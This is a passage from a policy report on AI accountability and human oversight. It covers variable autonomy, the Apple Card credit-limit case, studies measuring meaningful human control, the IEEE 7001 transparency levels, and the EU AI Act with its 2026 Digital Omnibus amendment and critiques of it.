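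If the robot injures somebody, an investigator can then look up who or what was in control at that moment, and who had assigned that control. Methnani and colleagues call this accountability by design. They would also assign roles to designers, policymakers and even bystanders, with help from everyone who affects the system or is affected by it. But the engineering doesn't force a company to go that far. A team could specify every handover between operator and robot without naming the manager who is accountable for a poor design.

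### The Apple Card

Methnani and colleagues test their proposal on the case of a credit card. Apple offered the card, and Goldman Sachs supplied the system that set credit limits. Some men received much higher limits than their wives, although some of the wives had better credit scores. Customers who complained were told that an algorithm had made the decision and that they could not challenge it. Apple's staff had no insight into Goldman's system, so they could not have said much more. Apple also made applicants wait six months to appeal.

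New York's financial regulator investigated and did not find unlawful discrimination against women, but it criticised the lack of transparency and the poor handling of appeals. The companies gave reasons for individual decisions only after the authorities stepped in.

*Let Me Take Over* proposes giving everyone in the chain a defined role, the information it requires, and a known person to contact when a customer appeals. If an appeal revealed bias, a person could take over the decision and have the system corrected for other applicants too. Methnani and colleagues think the companies might then have avoided the investigation.

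Most of this does not need variable autonomy. A bank could leave its model fully automatic and still train staff to explain and overturn refusals, and tell customers how to reach them. Methnani and colleagues make a good case that variable autonomy requires defined roles, but that does not make it necessary for defining them. They could reply that a manual review is a transfer of control. In that case, their proposal amounts to a working appeals process, at least for credit cards.

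Variable autonomy would help people who never complain, which an appeals process cannot do, if control shifted to a human before the decision. For example, the system could stop whenever it was about to give two spouses with shared finances very different credit limits, and pass both applications to an underwriter. Methnani and colleagues do not specify such a trigger for the Apple Card. Somebody would have to choose how large a difference counts, and a low threshold would send underwriters more cases than they could handle.

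They also consider other remedies, but object that better training data takes time and money and still cannot guarantee an unbiased model, that regular audits take a lot of work, and that having a person watch every decision is not feasible. These are reasonable objections, but training everyone in the chain is expensive too, and the paper does not compare the costs. An appeals desk also would not have solved the larger problem the regulator noted, that credit scores can perpetuate inequality even when lenders calculate them lawfully. Only legislators can change what is lawful, so that complaint belongs with them, at the political end of the chain.

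### Can anyone tell whether control is meaningful?

Methnani and colleagues acknowledge that an operator may not respond when the machine signals for help, and that a design that assumes an instant takeover can fail badly in a dangerous situation. They add that too much information overwhelms people and leaves them less aware of what is happening. The loss of skill they describe in fully automatic systems presumably also affects variable autonomy, because someone who rarely takes over gets little practice. They left quantitative analysis to future work.

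Methnani's team had proposed variable autonomy as a way to make systems responsible. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on robots with variable autonomy and asked how to develop it responsibly, including who should be accountable when control may shift unexpectedly. A care robot may let a patient with dementia miss medication if it does too little, or take away the patient's independence if it does too much. Reinmund's team found almost no qualitative evidence of how people experience such robots.

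Ways to measure meaningful human control have been slow to develop. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) accept that variable autonomy can ensure such control, but say designers have lacked metrics to verify that it does. They asked a focus group of five experts how to measure it in a team where robots pass moral decisions to humans, then proposed combining simulations with interviews. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) still found too little explicit guidance for practice, and increasingly divergent interpretations. Calvert also criticises a framework for autonomous weapons for considering only the operator and leaving out everyone earlier in the chain of responsibility. Theodorou made much the same complaint in Manchester.

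The most direct test so far is *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026). In a driving simulator in Delft, 24 drivers overtook traffic in a partly automated car that would steer towards a motorcyclist without warning. In the shared control mode, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time. In the traded control mode, a driver who pushed hard enough took over completely, and the automation resumed after the driver let go. Reinmund and colleagues classify traded control as a type of variable autonomy, but do not think shared control necessarily is one.

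Under traded control, drivers reacted more slowly, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and came closer in time to hitting the motorcyclist. George and colleagues deliberately tested a crude version of variable autonomy, without warnings or requests to take over, so the results don't show that variable autonomy is unsafe in general. They also recruited only people aged 23 to 36 from the university's community, and they present the results as preliminary evidence for their method.

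The drivers' opinions are more troubling for anyone who hopes to certify meaningful control. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between how people drove and how much control, understanding or responsibility they reported. They confirmed only one, that drivers who fought the steering wheel more felt that the car understood them less. Drivers who took over more often did not feel significantly more responsible, and those who reacted later felt more in control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The car followed a fixed path whatever the driver wanted, so it did not understand any of them. A manufacturer could apparently make drivers feel understood just by softening the steering, so a driver's satisfaction is poor evidence that the driver could have prevented a crash.

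## Standards, the AI Act and the European approach

Without a legal duty, a bank can skip testing its loan model, and a carmaker can settle for making drivers feel in control. When Aler Tubella and colleagues proposed the Glass-Box method in 2019, they also saw a risk that companies might adopt governance tools for which nobody is accountable. They compare such tools to privately owned militias, which lack effective accountability, and want standards and legislation to establish who is responsible for a tool because they own or use it.

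Suppose the nurse's bank hires a consultancy to monitor its loan model, and the consultancy's tool passes a model that discriminates. The bank blames the tool, and the consultancy replies that the bank chose the norms. The nurse may be worse off than without the monitoring, because the bank can now produce a certificate. The warning also applies to the assessment tool that Theodorou's own company, VeRAI, later began to build.

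The paper's historical example is the automatic lift. Engineers had fully developed it by 1900, but most people were too uncomfortable to ride in one. They changed their minds only after a strike paralysed New York in 1945 and the industry then ran a large publicity campaign. Around the same time, the American standards body updated its safety code for lifts. The example shows that good engineering does not win public trust by itself. It is weaker evidence that standards help to win it, since the publicity may account for most of the change.

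Theodorou also expects the threat of liability to encourage due diligence, which is partly why he advises developers to "document everything". But the same threat can discourage record-keeping. If a manager questions the loan model in a meeting, the minutes would help the nurse's lawyer, so a nervous bank may prefer not to keep minutes. This is a good reason for the law to require records directly.

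The companies that AI4EU interviewed preferred soft regulation, but they also said the EU's assessment list lacked a means of enforcement and a statement of who must do what. Some thought fines or certification would be a good incentive, though certification might attract lobbying. They also wanted EU-approved outside auditors.

### Policy at the centre of the life cycle

AI4EU proposed its own "responsible AI methodology", which Theodorou presented on a single slide. The methodology places an organisation's policy at the centre of an AI system's life cycle. The policy covers both ethical and legal duties, and the hope is that responsible AI becomes part of the organisation's culture.

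Theodorou's second talk at the winter school gives advice for each stage of a system's life. This advice probably shows what the slide means in practice. Following it, the bank would start with a policy that contains all the necessary definitions. Its developers would write requirements and check them against the policy and the law. During design, they might have to give up some accuracy for a model they can explain. Version control would let them trace a change in the scores to a change in the code. Testers would check that results are robust and reproducible, and keep in mind that a simulator covers only the situations its makers thought of. Before deployment, the bank would talk to the people affected and ask whether staff need training or will lose their jobs.

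Much of this is ordinary good software practice, as the interviewed companies pointed out about the EU's list. The policy connects the stages by giving everyone the same definition of fairness. It is also the weak point, because the bank writes it, and a bad policy can still be well documented. Neither talk reports a trial of the methodology.

Small organisations may not have anyone who can interpret a policy for each new system. In *Let it RAIN for Social Good*, Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum (2022), who also founded VeRAI, propose interpreting the policy once and reusing the result. Their framework, Responsible AI Norms (RAIN), stores norms in a graph. Each norm connects a value, a group of people, and a feature of a system that could threaten that value for that group. A norm applies only if the system has the feature, so nobody has to answer irrelevant questions, which was one of the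 main complaints about the EU's list of 131 questions.

In their example, a public buyer is considering a voice-controlled home system for elderly care. The assessment finds that the system processes data remotely only to collect marketing data. The system does well on national safety standards but badly on privacy, and the buyer rejects it. The developer could win the contract by processing the recordings on site, which is an ordinary technical and business problem.

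RAIN gives each value the worst score the system received under that value. Brännström and colleagues chose this rule to stop organisations from offsetting a serious failure with good work on something minor. The rule is crude, because a system with one serious privacy fault gets the same score as a system with five, but it makes serious faults hard to hide. The elderly-care case is hypothetical, and the researchers left field tests to future work. They based their example on the EU ethics guidelines and do not discuss the AI Act, although RAIN can merge several policies into one graph, so somebody could presumably add the Act.

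### Levels of transparency

Theodorou lists work on the IEEE's P7001 series and with two committees on AI standards, one international and one British. P7001 became IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems.

Different people need to know different things about a machine, so the standard defines separate levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and other expert advisers. The levels run from 0 (none) up to 5, and each describes something that an assessor can check.

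For a care robot that reminds a patient to take medication, level 1 for users means giving the patient written information about how the robot works, with example situations. Level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, the patient can ask the robot why it just did something and get a short, immediate explanation. At level 4, the patient can also ask what it would do in some other situation, and at level 5 the robot explains itself continuously and adapts to the patient's needs. An assessor can test for level 3 by waiting for a reminder, asking the robot why it gave it, and checking whether it explains. An accident investigator, by contrast, mainly needs a reliable recording of what the robot sensed and did.

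The standard does not specify which level a given robot should reach. A hospital could require level 3 for patients and a higher level for investigators in its contract with the supplier. Such a requirement is far more precise than a promise to be transparent. However, checking that an explanation appears is easier than checking that the patient understands it, and a level 3 explanation would not tell the patient who approved the medication schedule.

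### What Theodorou has said about regulation

Theodorou seems to have published no detailed assessment of the AI Act. The only direct comments are in posts from December 2024, which are weak evidence because the originals have not been found. In one, Theodorou reportedly described Brazil's AI bill as risk-based and influenced by the Act. In *AI laws and regulation in Brazil*, the law firm CMS also describes the bill, which Brazil had yet to enact, as risk-based.

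Theodorou also reportedly said that talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, serves to raise investment and derail regulation. This fits a complaint in the 2020 slides that loose definitions feed public misconceptions about "superintelligence". But his claim about AGI concerns motives, and a company can exaggerate to impress investors and still be right about how capable AI will become. Attention to powerful AI also does not always derail regulation. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and Parliament and the Council added one.

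In the 2020 talk, Theodorou was clearer about the kind of law he wanted. He said that legislation should enforce standards and make sure that legal accountability falls on the right people, and that "only some tuning of existing regulations" was necessary. The EU went much further, with a new regulation of 113 articles. On its overview page, *AI Act*, the Commission argues that existing law gave some protection but could not deal with the specific problems of AI, such as the difficulty of finding out why a system made a decision. It is unclear whether Theodorou has changed his position since 2020.

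### The Act's duties beside Theodorou's proposals

Theodorou and his co-authors have not compared their proposals with the Act article by article, so the parallels in this table are this report's interpretation. The duties listed are those for high-risk systems in the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| Article | Duty | Closest proposal | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find, reduce and keep reviewing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system against measures fixed in advance | Glass-Box norms, requirements and revision | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
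| 12, logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime | Records that allow someone to reconstruct a disputed decision | How much detail is enough for most systems |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | Meaningful human control and variable autonomy | How to show that oversight works |
| 43, conformity assessment | Show compliance before the system goes on the market | Audits against stated requirements | Whether anyone outside the company checks, for most listed uses |

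The two agree substantially. Both treat risk management as continuous, which matches the finding of McKinlay's team that alignment needs regular recalibration. Article 14 requires providers to consider people's tendency to rely too much on a machine, which was one of Methnani's objections to having a human merely supervise. Deployers have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer would not meet this duty by assigning oversight to a loan officer who cannot change a score. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) also concludes that an organisation must assign this responsibility to identifiable people, much as Theodorou's chain of responsibility requires.

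The Act also divides duties along the AI supply chain. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose model built by somebody else. The Act does not require this company to document every sample in a training set drawn from the web, a demand that would make no sense.

The Glass-Box method and the Act differ most in how precisely values must be defined. The Glass-Box method would require the bank to state which measure of fairness it means. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but it does not specify which measure to use, such as equal hiring rates or equal odds. *Complying with the EU AI Act* (2025) similarly criticises the Act for never defining "appropriate" traceability and explainability in technical terms.

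Legislators had some reason not to fix one measure of fairness in the Act. A single measure for hiring, lending and policing would be wrong for at least one of them, as Theodorou's insistence on context implies. The Act leaves the choice first to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A provider that follows one of their harmonised standards gets a legal presumption that its system meets the corresponding requirements. Without a standard, the provider has to interpret the Act alone. Following the voluntary IEEE 7001 gives no such presumption.

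The standards are late. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed both the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

Researchers have started to fill the gap. *Governance-as-Code* turns Articles 8 to 15 into 43 criteria that a computer can check, and replaces each vague standard with a declared threshold. The paper compares the results in two companies with a manual audit by experts. The method is similar in spirit to the Glass-Box approach and has the same limit, since a declared threshold may still be a bad one. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) found that concrete links between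 the Act's requirements and checks assessors could carry out remained limited, and that member states were unevenly prepared.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release, *AI Act* (2026). The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it took effect on 27 July, days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

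Its main effect was to postpone those duties, by 16 months for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. The delay was partly due to the missing standards. The law also removes overlapping safety rules for machinery and, as Philip Haynes notes in *EU AI Act implementation*, simplifies obligations for smaller organisations. It is stricter in one area, banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

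The timetable now looks like this:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, and most rules on governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including new transparency duties, with enforcement by the Commission and national authorities |
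| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on sexual images, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for certain systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, a company may not sell an app that undresses people in photographs, and the provider of a large language model has to meet the rules for general-purpose models. But the four articles in the comparison do not yet bind the nurse's bank or the supplier of its loan model. Until December 2027, the nurse has to rely on older law, such as the rules on data protection and discrimination.

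### Too weak or too heavy

The legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung argue in *The European Union's AI Act* that the Act may protect people much less than it promises, because it hands critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or means of redress.

The nurse's case shows how serious this could be, even once every duty applies. The company that built the loan model decides which risks are acceptable, chooses a measure of fairness, tests its own product and signs the declaration of conformity. Article 43 does not require an outside assessor for credit scoring. If the company follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it complies. The people who wrote the standard are mostly technical experts, not judges or elected representatives. The nurse can demand an explanation and complain to a supervisory authority, but the Act gives no right to a new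 decision. The bank can answer any complaint with evidence that it followed the rules.

Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, objects to the focus on risk itself, because the Act does not put principles made specifically for AI at its centre. A bank's managers, for example, can list discrimination as a risk, reduce it somewhat and call the remainder acceptable, although a right not to suffer discrimination is not supposed to allow an acceptable amount of it. Interviews with people in industry give some support to the doubts about self-assessment. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) found that in many firms nobody was clearly responsible for AI governance, and that firms relied on suppliers' claims of compliance that were often unverified. It recommends independent audits. Theodorou's work also supports such audits, but the compliance contracts he proposed with Aler Tubella would let a company's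 staff write most of the rules.

Others think the Act already demands too much. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that it overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus provided more time but made mostly cosmetic changes. Gabriele Mazzini, whom the investment firm Brighteye describes as the person who wrote the Act, complains in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that the EU institutions kept adding to the text instead of refining it. Mazzini thinks the additions made the Act more complex and less certain, and that it may be difficult to implement.

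The case for these complaints is strong. The costs apply to every system in a high-risk category, even one that harms nobody, and are hardest on small lenders with few lawyers. European law already prohibits many kinds of discrimination and lets people contest some automated decisions, so some of the new paperwork may add no protection. Companies in the AI4EU interviews had likewise warned that assessments would duplicate rules they already followed. If a lender cannot tell what the Act requires, it may go back to human clerks, whose prejudices are not logged.

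The burden varies by duty, however. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) followed three compliance measures for eight weeks after a workshop with developers. Logging fitted what the developers already wanted to do, and telling users they were dealing with AI mostly meant documenting existing practice. Only technical documentation was an extra burden. This is one small case, but it suggests that legislators could shorten the documentation and keep the logs, which the nurse would need to contest a refusal. They could also give people like the nurse a right to an outside review of the decision. This would cost a careful lender fairly little, because the lender would pay only when somebody complained.
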